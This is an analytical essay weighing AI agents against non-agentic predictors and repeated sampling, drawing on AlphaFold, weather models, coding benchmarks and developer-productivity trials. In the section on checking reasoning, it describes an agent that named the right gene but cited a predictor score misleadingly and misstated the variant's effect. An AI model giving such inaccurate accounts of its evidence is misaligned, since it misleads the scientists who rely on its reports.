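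AlphaFold 2 won CASP14 in 2020 by a wide margin. Its median error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best method's was 2.8. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* defines CASP's main score as the average of the percentages of amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. A prediction with 80% within 1 ångström, 90% within 2 and all of them within 4 would score (80 + 90 + 100 + 100) / 4 = 92.5. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4, about as good as an experiment. According to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, before the assessor Nick Grishin knew whose entry it was, he said that the group was either close to solving the folding problem or had cheated somehow.

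All the entrants were predicting structures, so AlphaFold's margin doesn't show how a predictor compares with an agent. But the contest gives a rough idea of what human judgement added to older methods. *Protein Structure Prediction* reports accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. The Baker group, which came second, averaged 0.74 with people involved and 0.64 with its automatic server. On the hardest targets the figures were 0.61 and 0.38. AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.91 overall and 0.84 on the hardest targets. The Baker group's two entries may have differed in other ways, but expert work around a predictor seems to have helped a good deal, and a better predictor seems to have helped more.

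### What went into AlphaFold

The Protein Data Bank had 7 structures when it opened in 1971, too few for AlphaFold 2 to learn much from. By the time DeepMind trained the model, biologists had determined the structures of around 100,000 different proteins.

*RCSB Protein Data Bank*, a paper from the American organisation that helps run the Protein Data Bank (PDB), conservatively estimates that replacing the archive's contents would cost more than $13 billion. *Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB* gives an earlier estimate of $1–10 billion for nearly 90,000 structures; its figure of about $70,000 per structure implies a total of about $6.3 billion. Laboratory work accounts for almost all of the cost, since archiving a structure costs only about 1% as much as determining it, according to *Structural biology data archiving*.

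AlphaFold 2 also relied on public databases with billions of protein sequences. When Jumper and colleagues removed two of these databases, built largely from environmental samples, the average CASP14 score fell by 6.1 points.

DeepMind's own use of computing was modest by comparison. One training run used 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips for about 11 days. Google rates each two-core chip at about 123 trillion operations a second, so the run used at most 87 petaflop/s-days, about a ninth of what OpenAI Five used. The whole system needed several such runs, because DeepMind trained five final models as well as the first one, and the figure excludes experiments during development. The paper lists 34 authors but gives no budget.

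The PDB was open to every group at CASP, so AlphaFold 2 must have beaten the others because of DeepMind's methods, staff and computing power. But without the PDB, no group could have trained such a predictor. DeepMind got this data for free, as OpenAI got the text it used to train GPT-3.

AlphaFold therefore shows that V_N, the value of non-agentic AI, can be very high in a field after billions of dollars of investment. It doesn't show that predictors outperform agents at equal investment, because nobody has spent a similar amount on an agent for the same problem. It also gives funders some reason for caution, since a field without an equivalent of the PDB may need one before it can have its own AlphaFold.

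### When a prediction is enough

AlphaFold had several advantages besides data. The question is the same for every protein, CASP provided an objective score, and biologists could act on the answer themselves. Crystallographers, for instance, use predicted structures to help interpret their X-ray measurements.

AlphaFold 2 does worse when data are scarce or the task changes. Its accuracy falls substantially for proteins with fewer than about 30 related sequences. It also largely fails to predict how a single destabilising mutation disrupts a protein's structure, according to *AI for Biologists*, a review of AI models in biology (Cai, Kleist and colleagues, 2026).

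People also cite AlphaFold because it succeeded so completely, which makes it a poor guide to how well predictors usually do. An advocate of agents could just as easily pick AlphaGo. A fair assessment would list the fields where researchers had built predictors and count how many did well. No such count is available, but weather forecasting and cell biology suggest that results vary widely.

### Weather forecasting

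The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs two global forecasting systems. The older one, IFS, simulates the physics of the atmosphere, while the newer one, AIFS, was trained on past weather data. *Beyond Resolution* (2025) reports that AIFS went into operation in February 2025. In July, ECMWF added a version that produces 51 forecasts at once to show the range of possible outcomes. AIFS makes a 10-day forecast in minutes and uses about a thousandth of the energy of conventional systems.

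*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) finds that AIFS gains about a day over IFS in forecasting surface sunlight and wind speed at 100 metres, so its six-day forecasts of these are roughly as good as IFS's five-day forecasts. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) reports that AIFS forecasts ocean wave height with about 10% less error than ECMWF's operational wave model.

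At individual weather stations, though, IFS often does better. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared the two systems in the tropics and in the regions north and south of them. The uncorrected IFS forecasts were better in all three regions at every range from 1 to 15 days. After statistical correction for each system's typical errors, AIFS was better at every range in the tropics, but IFS remained clearly better in the north under one of the two correction methods. *Beyond Resolution* still describes IFS as the backbone of European forecasting.

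Weather suits prediction for much the same reasons as protein structure. The question is fixed, forecasters can soon check each forecast against the actual weather, and airlines and power companies can decide for themselves how to act on the forecasts. Weather models also benefit from a large public investment. Norway's weather service trained its own model, Bris, partly on ERA5, a record of past weather that ECMWF reconstructs from old observations using a physics model.

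AIFS is good evidence that a learned predictor can become useful in practice within a few years. But neither AIFS nor IFS is an agent, so comparing them provides little evidence about agents, except that forecasters have not needed one to get these gains.

### Predicting how cells respond

Biologists want to predict what happens to a cell when they switch off one of its genes, partly because this could suggest targets for drugs. They have built large models to do this, some trained on data from tens of millions of cells. Cai and colleagues report that simple linear models, or even the average of the training data, have matched or beaten the large models in several independent tests.

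The number of cells is misleading, because most of the data describe cells that nobody has altered. Such data show which genes tend to be active together, but not which gene affects which. Sequencing also destroys the cell, so researchers can't measure the same cell before and after a change and have to compare separate groups of cells.

The common measures are also a problem, because a model can score well just by predicting the average response to any change. Cai and colleagues note that when researchers calibrated the measures better, several of the large models beat the simple baselines. So the models may be better than they first seemed, but after years of work biologists still disagree about whether they help, and there is no such disagreement about AlphaFold.

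This failure doesn't show that an agent would do better. The missing data are records of interventions, which researchers can collect in a large experiment planned in advance. An agent that chose each experiment based on earlier results might need fewer experiments, because each result could narrow down what to test next, as in binary search. Cai and colleagues suggest combining agents with robotic laboratories to extend these models beyond their existing data, but someone would have to build and pay for the laboratories.

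### Agents that use predictors

Newer predictors cover more of biology. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with each other and with other molecules. AlphaGenome takes up to a million letters of DNA as input and predicts properties such as how active the genes are. Other models design new proteins, but in a study of 614 designs cited by Cai and colleagues, confidence scores were poor at separating the designs that worked from those that didn't. Agents built on language models now use many of these systems as tools.

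*Auto-Research Agent on MSA Organization to Improve Protein-Protein Complex Structure Prediction* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) directly tests what an agent adds. AlphaFold 3 normally uses a fixed procedure to select and arrange the related sequences it works from. Zhang and colleagues had an agent do this instead. For each group of proteins, the agent tried a selection, checked AlphaFold 3's confidence scores, and tried again. They compared the two methods on 1,015 points of contact between proteins, scoring each from 0 to 1.

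The overall gains were small. The average score rose from 0.584 to 0.604 on one set of problems, from 0.556 to 0.583 on another, and from 0.583 to 0.624 on the third. Gains were larger for proteins from different species, where the usual procedure is unreliable. In one extreme case, 84.5% of the 16,384 rows of sequences contained only relatives of an artificial protein in the complex. The agent cut the rows to 425, and the score rose from 0.048 to 0.866.

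The agent ran AlphaFold 3 about six extra times per problem while searching, and its language model added further cost. The main comparison is with single fixed recipes. A stricter one would let ordinary software try six or seven recipes and keep the result with the highest confidence. The agent's results also depended on the quality of those confidence scores. On the first set of problems, it lost about 40% of the improvement it had found because it chose the wrong version at the end.

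*MADE* (Malik, Doherty and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with and without predictors in the search for new materials. Each system could submit 50 candidate crystals per run for evaluation. Two kinds of specialised model were available: a generator that proposes crystal structures and a scorer that estimates how stable they are. The table shows the average share of submissions that were new, distinct, and stable or nearly so.

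| System | Successful submissions |
|---|---|
| Random structures | 12% |
| Generator, with random choice of candidates | 19% |
| Generator and scorer in a fixed pipeline | 39% |
| Agent with generator and scorer | 40% |
| Agent with generator only | 46% |
| Agent with scorer only | 32% |

With the same two models, the agent and the fixed pipeline did equally well on average. Both got 50 evaluations, but this comparison leaves out the cost of running the agent's language model. Results also varied by material. In further tests, the agent scored 82% on halides to the pipeline's 68%, but 40% on oxides to the pipeline's 50%.

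The agent did worse without the generator but better without the scorer. Malik and colleagues suggest that the scorer's errors may have misled the agent. They also found that planning mattered more when a material could contain more elements, which fits the theory that adapting is most valuable in large searches. But the evaluations came from another learned model rather than laboratory tests, so some of the crystals rated stable may not be.

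A language model can also take in a predictor's internal representation of DNA directly. Cai and colleagues describe BioReason, which does this to judge whether a genetic variant causes disease. The language model alone was right 49% of the time, and adding the DNA model Evo 2 raised this to 80%. However, researchers later found that BioReason was just as accurate when they shuffled its biological inputs, so the extra accuracy may not have come from reading the DNA.

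### Does the agent replace the predictor or the scientist?

In most of these examples, the agent takes over work that a scientist or a fixed script used to do. Zhang and colleagues' agent chose the inputs, but AlphaFold 3 still predicted every structure. Cai and colleagues point out that an agent assembled from existing software can't accurately predict an unknown structure without AlphaFold or something like it. Once the agent has the structure, it can compare it with known ones and plan follow-up experiments.

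If agency were inherently much more useful in every domain, agents should eventually replace AlphaFold too, despite its head start. Agents have so far mostly taken over the steps before and after the prediction, so they still benefit from money spent on better predictors.

There are also some signs of agents replacing predictors. *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta* (Teneggi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that controls Rosetta, a program that designs proteins using physics. The agent matched specialised machine-learning models on ordinary proteins, and also worked with unusual building blocks that those models can't handle. It needed specialised software, but not a specialised predictor. *El Agente Fármaco* (2026), which describes an agent for drug discovery, leaves open whether models trained for the field have any advantage over general ones.

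*El Agente Fármaco* also predicts that the jobs of medicinal chemists, who decide what to make, and computational chemists, who run the simulations, will merge. Understanding how a drug works would then matter more than knowing how to run the software. But scientists still do much of the work. Cai and colleagues note that people ran the experiments and interpreted the results even in recent high-profile studies of agents.

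Scientists should check an agent's reasoning as well as its answer. In one example, an agent using AlphaGenome had to find the gene through which a cholesterol-linked variant acts. It correctly named SORT1 and cited AlphaGenome's score as evidence, but AlphaGenome had scored two other genes higher. The agent also reported that the variant reduces SORT1's activity, but experiments show that the variant increases it. A scientist who checked only the gene's name would have concluded that the agent had used the predictor properly.

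## Which does better when the same model gets the same budget?

An agent may beat a simpler system because it has a larger budget. The agent that selected inputs for AlphaFold 3, for example, ran the predictor about six extra times per problem. To rule this out, researchers can run the same model as an agent and as a simple source of answers, with the same running cost for each. This is the closest thing to a controlled test of agency. It covers only one of the three senses, running in a loop, because both versions have the same training and neither waits for a person's approval.

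### Repeated answers against an agent

*When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (Dong and Shigida, 2026) reports the clearest test of this kind. It used 216 problems from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests. Each problem is self-contained and asks for a short program, which the site automatically accepts or rejects. The models tested included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. All of them were released before the problems appeared, so they could not have memorised the solutions.

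Dong and Shigida compared three ways of spending up to $2 on each problem:

- Independent answers: the model writes a complete program from the problem statement, without seeing its earlier attempts. This repeats until the judge accepts a program or the money runs out.
- One agent: a single run of SWE-agent, software that gives the model a terminal. The model can write code, test it, submit it to the judge and use the verdict to decide what to try next.
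- Three agents: three separate SWE-agent runs, each with a third of the money.

The first method is non-agentic because fixed software submits the programs and the model never uses the result of one attempt to choose the next.

Independent answers solved more problems than either agent method at every budget, for every model and in all three of the site's difficulty divisions. The agents were furthest behind at small budgets, and the gap narrowed only slightly as budgets grew. Dong and Shigida also ran the comparison with a cap of 50 model calls per problem instead of a cap on money, and independent answers again solved more. The agents' higher cost per call therefore explains only part of the gap, because they also achieved less per call.

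To find out why, Dong and Shigida had another model, GPT-4.1, classify the weaknesses in the agents' unsuccessful runs. The most common, at 19.3%, was an algorithm too slow for the problem. Another 7.4% involved repeatedly trying similar wrong ideas, and 7.0% involved poor debugging. An agent tends to keep repairing its first idea, while a fresh attempt can start from a different one. This fits the theory of adaptive choice, in which the benefit of adapting is limited by how informative each result is. A rejection shows that a program is wrong or slow, but rarely which algorithm would work.

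Newer models still get stuck repeating actions without learning anything new. *DeLoop* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 48% of the runs where this happened and in 12% of its other runs. Some of this difference may arise because hard tasks cause both the repetition and the failure.

Long runs are also expensive, because each call includes the conversation so far. On one problem that Dong and Shigida studied closely, doubling the number of calls roughly quadrupled the agent's cost.

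### Chance of failure per dollar

Dong and Shigida derive a measure for comparing methods that differ in both price and success rate. Suppose that one attempt at a problem costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, and that attempts are independent. A budget of C dollars buys C/c attempts, and the probability that all of them fail is:

(1 − p)^(C/c) = e^(−C·m), where m = −ln(1 − p)/c

The method with the larger m is therefore less likely to fail. Mixing methods doesn't help. If a user spends x₁ dollars on one method and x₂ on another, the probability of failure is e^(−(x₁m₁ + x₂m₂)), and moving money to the method with the larger m always reduces it. (This treats attempts as divisible, which is reasonable when the budget is large compared with the cost of one attempt.)

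The table gives an example with invented numbers.

| | Single answer | Agent run |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, p | 10% | 40% |
| Cost, c | $0.05 | $0.50 |
| m | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Chance of success with $0.50 | 65% | 40% |
| Chance of success with $2 | 99% | 87% |

The agent succeeds 40% of the time and a single answer 10%, but the agent costs ten times as much. For the price of one agent run, the model can give ten answers, and at least one of them is right 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10 = 0.65). To match this, the agent would have to succeed 65% of the time at its current price, or cost no more than about $0.24 at its current success rate.

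An agent run can also be too long. If its cost grows faster than its chance of success, it is better to stop it after a certain number of calls and start again. Dong and Shigida found that the best spending limit per run was finite in their experiment. A better limit might have helped the agents, but splitting the budget across three runs did not let them catch up.

The formula applies to one problem at a time, so using a benchmark's average success rate can give misleading results. Suppose the model has a 20% chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest. Its average is still 10%, but ten answers now solve only about 45% of the problems, because repeated attempts never solve the second half. When problems differ like this, a mixture of methods can be best across the whole set, as Dong and Shigida acknowledge.

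### Who picks the right answer?

The 65% also depends on an automatic judge that picks out the correct answer for free. A user who can't tell which of the ten programs works has to choose at random, which brings the chance of success back down to 10%. The agent, at 40%, is then the better choice. A person could check all ten programs, but their time could easily cost more than the programs did.

Both sides could use the Codeforces judge, so the comparison was fair in that respect. But few jobs come with such a judge. In most software work, for instance, the developer has to write both the code and the tests, and the tests can be wrong.

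### Software repair

Researchers have compared agents with simpler methods most often on SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports and feature requests from software projects on GitHub. The system gets a description of the problem and the project's code, and must change the code so that a set of tests passes. It can run the project's existing tests, but it can't keep submitting fixes until the benchmark accepts one.

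In 2024 most leading systems on SWE-bench were agents. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether they needed to be. Their system, also called Agentless, follows a fixed procedure:

1. The model reads the description and a list of the project's files, and names the files most likely to need changes. A search for similar text adds others.
2. It reads an outline of those files and picks out the relevant classes and functions, then the exact places to edit. It makes this last choice four times.
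3. It writes ten possible fixes for each of the four choices, 40 in all.
4. It writes tests that should reproduce the fault. Software runs these and the project's own tests, discards the fixes that do worst, and submits the most common one left.

Agentless runs its steps in an order set by its programmers, so the model never decides what to do next, though each step uses the results of earlier ones. With GPT-4o, it solved 32% of 300 problems at an average cost of $0.70. SWE-agent solved 23% at $1.62 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 18% at $2.51 with GPT-4.

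Agentless solved more problems than any open-source agent at the time, but it was not always cheaper. Moatless, an agent that also used GPT-4o, solved 24.7% at $0.14, a fifth of Agentless's price. Several commercial agents with undisclosed costs solved more than Agentless, up to 43%. The result therefore shows that a fixed procedure could compete with agents in 2024, but it doesn't show that the procedure was better at equal cost.

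Agentless also shows how unreliable a model's own tests can be for checking fixes. The model wrote a test that seemed to reproduce the fault for 213 of the 300 problems, but only 94 of those tests passed when Xia and colleagues applied the developers' correct fix.

### Putting the whole project in the prompt

In *Putting It All into Context*, Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2025) also removed most of the procedure. An agent usually has to search a project for the relevant code, but all the files exist from the start, so a model that accepts very long prompts can read them at once. Jiang and colleagues filled the prompt with as much of the project as would fit and asked for a fix. They sampled eight fixes per problem and chose one using tests and a majority vote.

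The study compared this method with Agentless and with CodeAct, an agent from the open-source project OpenHands, on the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of SWE-bench.

| Method | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project in the prompt | 38.0% | 50.8% | not tested | $2.60 |
| Agentless | 32.0% | 47.8% | 45.2% | $0.25 |
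| CodeAct agent | 18.8% | 46.4% | 58.0% | $0.87 |

The method without an agent did best with both Gemini models, but the agent did clearly better with Claude. A whole project did not fit in Claude's prompt, so Jiang and colleagues had Gemini choose six files for Claude to work from. Claude scored only 48.6% this way.

The comparison holds the model fixed but not the cost. One long-prompt solution costs as much as three CodeAct runs or ten Agentless ones. Jiang and colleagues estimate that storing a project's text between questions would cut the long-prompt cost to about $0.73, but only for users who keep asking about the same code.

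The low score for CodeAct with Gemini 1.5 Pro is also suspect, because nobody had adapted the agent to that model. Jiang and colleagues raised Agentless's score with Gemini 1.5 Pro from 11% to 32% by adapting it to the model.

In their tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system chose a correct fix for 50.8% of problems. A perfect judge would have raised that to 60.2%, the share of problems for which at least one of the eight fixes was correct.

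In a newer test, by contrast, the agent did better. Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, gave GPT-5-nano, a small model, 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified. It solved 31% in an agent loop, but none when it had to write each fix in one attempt from a long prompt that contained every file it needed. Finding the right files therefore can't be the loop's only benefit. Successful agent runs were fairly short, and Raju and colleagues think agents do well because they divide the work into small steps.

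Part of this difference may come from the answer format. Many of the single attempts gave wrong line numbers or referred to files that didn't exist. An agent can notice and correct these mistakes when an edit fails. Jiang and colleagues avoided wrong line numbers by asking the model to quote the code it wanted to replace. Raju and colleagues also compared one attempt with a run of many steps, so the budgets were far from equal.

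### What counts as an equal budget?

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) argues that reports of an agent's accuracy should include its cost. The paper plots accuracy against cost to find the systems that no other system beats on both. In its tests, complex agents were no more accurate than simple ones, although some cost orders of magnitude more. Since the simple systems were also agents, this is evidence against complexity rather than against agency.

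Researchers can set equal budgets in dollars, tokens, calls or time, and the choice can change the ranking. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 was among the best models for its token use on three of eight benchmarks, but among the best for its cost on only one. A model with a high price per token looks better when researchers count tokens than when they count dollars.

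Studies comparing several agents with one have the same difficulty. Kim, Gu and colleagues, in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), examined tasks such as editing code and using a terminal. According to *PACE* (2026), Kim and colleagues concluded that extra agents stop helping once a single agent is capable, because the agents spend effort coordinating and pass on each other's errors. They matched the maximum number of iterations and the average reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per trial. But *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) notes that single agents took 7.2 turns on average while centrally coordinated groups took 27.7, and that Kim and colleagues describe no enforced limit on tokens.

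Tran and Kiela, in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), gave single-agent and multi-agent systems the same limit on thinking tokens for questions that required combining several facts. According to *PACE*'s summary of the results, a debate among several agents beat one agent by 7.7 percentage points with 100 tokens, but so small a limit cut off the reasoning of both. With 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, the single agent led by 2.3 to 3.5 points. The match was imperfect because it applied to the tokens allowed, not the tokens used. When allowed 10,000, Gemini 2.5 Flash used fewer than 1,300 by its own count.

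An agent may also waste its budget if it isn't told how much is left. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that allowing an agent more tool calls did not by itself improve its results. The agent used the extra calls better when a small add-on kept it informed of its remaining budget.

The software around the model, often called its scaffold, makes a large difference too. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a comparison on GAIA, a test for general assistants, in which changing the scaffold moved the same model's score by up to 28 points. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% on CORE-Bench with each of two scaffolds, but *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. In the Codeforces test, however, Dong and Shigida tried only one agent framework, a version of SWE-agent they adapted to programming contests,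 and they accept that a more specialised agent might do better.

### Many attempts and training by reward

A similar trade-off appears with agency in a different sense, training by reward (reinforcement learning). In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue and colleagues compared pretrained models with versions that had also had this training. They gave both many attempts at problems in maths, coding and visual reasoning, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The reward-trained models did better with one attempt or a few, but the pretrained models solved more problems when the number of attempts was large.

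An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a pretrained model has a 5% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. Training by reward raises this to 90% on 60% of the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest. With one attempt per problem, the pretrained model solves 5% of the problems and the trained one 54%. With 100 attempts, the pretrained model solves over 99%, while the trained one solves at most 60%.

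Yue and colleagues concluded that the reinforcement learning they studied made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but did not enable them to produce new ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes that this limit is general, arguing that reinforcement learning can extend a model's reasoning if the training follows a curriculum.

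Even if Yue and colleagues are right, the pretrained model's advantage depends on having a way to pick out one right answer among hundreds of wrong ones. A user who wants one answer and can't check it is better off with the reward-trained model.

### Newer models

*Improving Constraint Models with LLM Agents* (Voboril and Szeider, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication with 2026 models. It studies constraint programming, in which a user describes a problem, such as scheduling jobs, as a set of variables and rules, and a program called a solver looks for the best solution. How quickly the solver makes progress can depend greatly on how the user describes the problem.

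The agent rewrites the description, runs the solver on three small examples, and checks that the solutions obey the original rules. If they don't, it looks for the error and tries again. It stops after five correct versions or twenty attempts, then chooses the best. Over 15 problems, with ten agent runs and ten test cases for each, the new description led to a better solution in 1,028 of 1,500 comparisons, or 68.5%.

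Voboril and Szeider then removed the loop. The model wrote the same number of candidates independently, and software used the same tools to check them and choose one. The rate of improvement was comparable to the agent's. As on Codeforces, the task was self-contained and could be checked automatically, but here independent answers only roughly matched the agent. The test gave both methods the same number of candidates rather than the same dollar budget, so it doesn't show which was cheaper.

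Cost depended heavily on the choice of model. In a smaller comparison of nine models, agents using Claude Fable 5 improved 38 of 40 test cases at an average cost of $4.08 per run. Agents using GPT 5.6 Sol improved 33 at $0.22 per run, so 18 of their runs would fit within the price of one run with Claude Fable 5.

### Does the model already have the information?

Independent answers did well on Codeforces and in constraint programming because the prompt contained everything the model needed. If the prompt lacks a necessary fact, generating more answers doesn't supply it. For example, a model asked which version of a program is installed on a particular server can only guess, while an agent can run a command to find out. A method with no chance of success has p = 0 in the formula, so m = 0 and it loses whatever its price.

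Some tests show the benefit of looking things up. *Archi* (2026), which describes an assistant for the CMS particle-physics experiment, compared an agent that could search repeatedly with a system that searched only once. The agent gave better answers but took longer. In *AgenticIE*, Colakoglu, Solmaz and Fürst (2025) used GPT-4o to extract information from 80 documents about construction products, some of them scanned. An agent that chose its own tools scored 0.783 on a measure of overlap with the correct text, while GPT-4o scored 0.703 in a single pass. Neither test compared the systems at equal cost, so some of the advantage may come from extra computing.

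Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) studied tasks that a language model can rarely do well from its own knowledge, such as estimating a galaxy's redshift from images (*Agents Are Systems, Not Models*). In most of the tasks, the agent had to find a suitable specialist model and work out how to run it. The researchers varied how much they told the agent, from only the task to a full recipe. This information affected the results more than the time limit or the size of the language model did, and also reduced the cost. Extra time helped only if the agent had enough information or a capable enough model.

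Someone who already has the information can therefore save the agent much of its work by writing it into the prompt, but if nobody has it, the agent has to find it. Wiedmann and colleagues also found that about 54% of the variation in scores was between repeated runs of the same set-up, so comparing one run of each system could easily give the wrong result.

Software repair falls between these cases. The code is available from the start, but a developer often has to run a program to learn how it behaves. This may be why long prompts did better with Gemini, while the agent did better with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5-nano.

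The evidence therefore favours loops when the model must act to get the information it needs. When the problem is self-contained and a cheap, reliable check exists, independent answers can do as well or better for the same money. A developer can find out which case applies by trying the simpler method first. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) cites a guide that recommends testing whether a single model call, with relevant documents and examples, is good enough before building an agent.

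None of these tests equalized the training the model had received for each use. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers can train a model on the results of its tool calls or on the quality of its final answers. Practice using a terminal will make a model better as an agent, while practice on contest problems will make it better at answering them directly. Models have some skill at working in a loop even before this practice. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) tested six open models at that stage, and they solved between 7% and 38% of SWE-bench Verified with SWE-agent. But comparing the two uses on an equal running budget can't show how much of an agent's score comes from the loop and how much from the training.

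## How much human attention do agents save?

The equal-budget tests didn't count users' time, which can cost far more than the computing. If agents have an intrinsic advantage, it most likely comes from needing less of that time.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows why human steps matter so much. If people account for a fraction q of the time a process takes, and everything else becomes s times faster, the speed of the whole process rises by a factor of:

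1 / (q + (1 − q)/s)

Suppose a task takes an hour and half of that is human work, so q = 0.5. Making the machine's half ten times faster makes the whole task 1.8 times faster, and even if the machine took no time, the task would be at most twice as fast. If an agent cuts the human work from 30 minutes to 6, the task could take as little as 6 minutes, which is ten times faster.

The law also limits how much time an agent can save by taking over only part of a job. In a blog post, Dubach cites monitoring of 250,000 software developers that found the median developer writes code for 52 minutes a day, or about 11% of a 40-hour week. If AI wrote all of that code instantly and changed nothing else, developers would get through their work only about 12% faster. To save much more time, an agent has to take over other work, such as testing and reading code.

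### The price of checking

The earlier comparison between single answers ($0.05 each, right 10% of the time) and agent runs ($0.50 each, right 40% of the time) can include human time. With a free automatic judge, repeated single answers were the better buy. Now suppose that a person has to check every attempt, at a cost of h dollars. The measure that Dong and Shigida use to compare methods becomes −ln(1 − p)/(c + h), and the two methods are equally good when:

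0.105 / (0.05 + h) = 0.511 / (0.50 + h)

This gives an h of about $0.07. If checking costs less than that, repeated answers win, and if it costs more, the agent wins.

| Cost of checking one attempt | Measure for single answers | Measure for agent runs |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| $0.07 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| $1 | 0.10 | 0.34 |

Seven cents buys about four seconds of work from someone paid $60 an hour. Checking a program takes longer than that, so in this example the agent is cheaper whenever a person has to do the checking.

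But this assumes that both kinds of attempt take equally long to check. An agent that has edited a dozen files may leave much more to read than a single answer. If checking its work takes five times as long, single answers need less human attention in this example at any value of h. The agent's advantage therefore depends on how much attention people spend on its work, while it runs and afterwards.

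### Trials of time saved

Early coding tools saved time without acting by themselves. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes a 2022 experiment in which 95 freelance programmers did a standard task, some with GitHub Copilot, which then only suggested code as they typed. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) put the speedup at 56%, but point out that the task, a very basic web server, was unlike most software work. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a more realistic task. Three AI features cut the time by about 21%, though with a wide margin of error.

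Becker and colleagues at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers. The developers listed real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly all of the 246 tasks, a 50/50 random draw decided whether the developer could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, including its agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

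The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, but they also had to write prompts, wait for the AI (4% of their time), and review and clean up its output (9%). They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. These developers knew their large, old projects very well, so the AI could help them less than it would help a newcomer.

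Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer agents, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The 10 developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The trial therefore probably missed the cases where AI saves the most time. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates a speedup of about 20% after adjusting for this with assumptions chosen to favour a large effect.

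The time a task takes is also a poor measure of the attention it requires. Some developers worked on something else while the agent was running, and METR could not reliably time those who ran several agents at once. An agent can save a lot of attention even if it finishes no sooner than a person would.

Asking people directly doesn't solve the problem. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2. METR's staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

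### Approvals and interruptions

Records of how people use agents show more directly how much attention the work takes. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval by default before writing a file or running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that users therefore can't start a large task and walk away. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber puts the approval rate at 93%, which means users handle about 14 requests for each one they refuse.

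Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows what users do about this. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude Code starts working until it stops.)

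Anthropic interprets this as people no longer approving each step and instead watching for trouble. That would save some attention, but watching takes attention too. People who trusted the agent from the start may be more likely to reach 750 sessions, so experience may not explain the whole difference.

Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is the best sign in the data that better agents need less help. But the count doesn't measure how long each intervention took or how long people spent reading the results.

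Most use of Claude Code is still a rapid exchange between user and agent. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, although the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The agent also stops to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of these stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches. Letting the agent act without approval does not save the attention these questions take, because the agent may have no other way to find out what the user wants.

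### Review after the work

An agent may save a person's attention while it works but require some of it later, when someone has to check and repair the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task takes an hour of a developer's attention with a non-agentic tool, including all checks and repairs. With an agent, the developer spends 5 minutes giving instructions and 20 minutes reviewing the result. There is also a 10% chance of a fault that takes five hours to repair, which adds 30 minutes on average. The agent seems to save 55 minutes if only the time spent giving instructions is counted, but it saves an average of 5 minutes once review and repairs are included.

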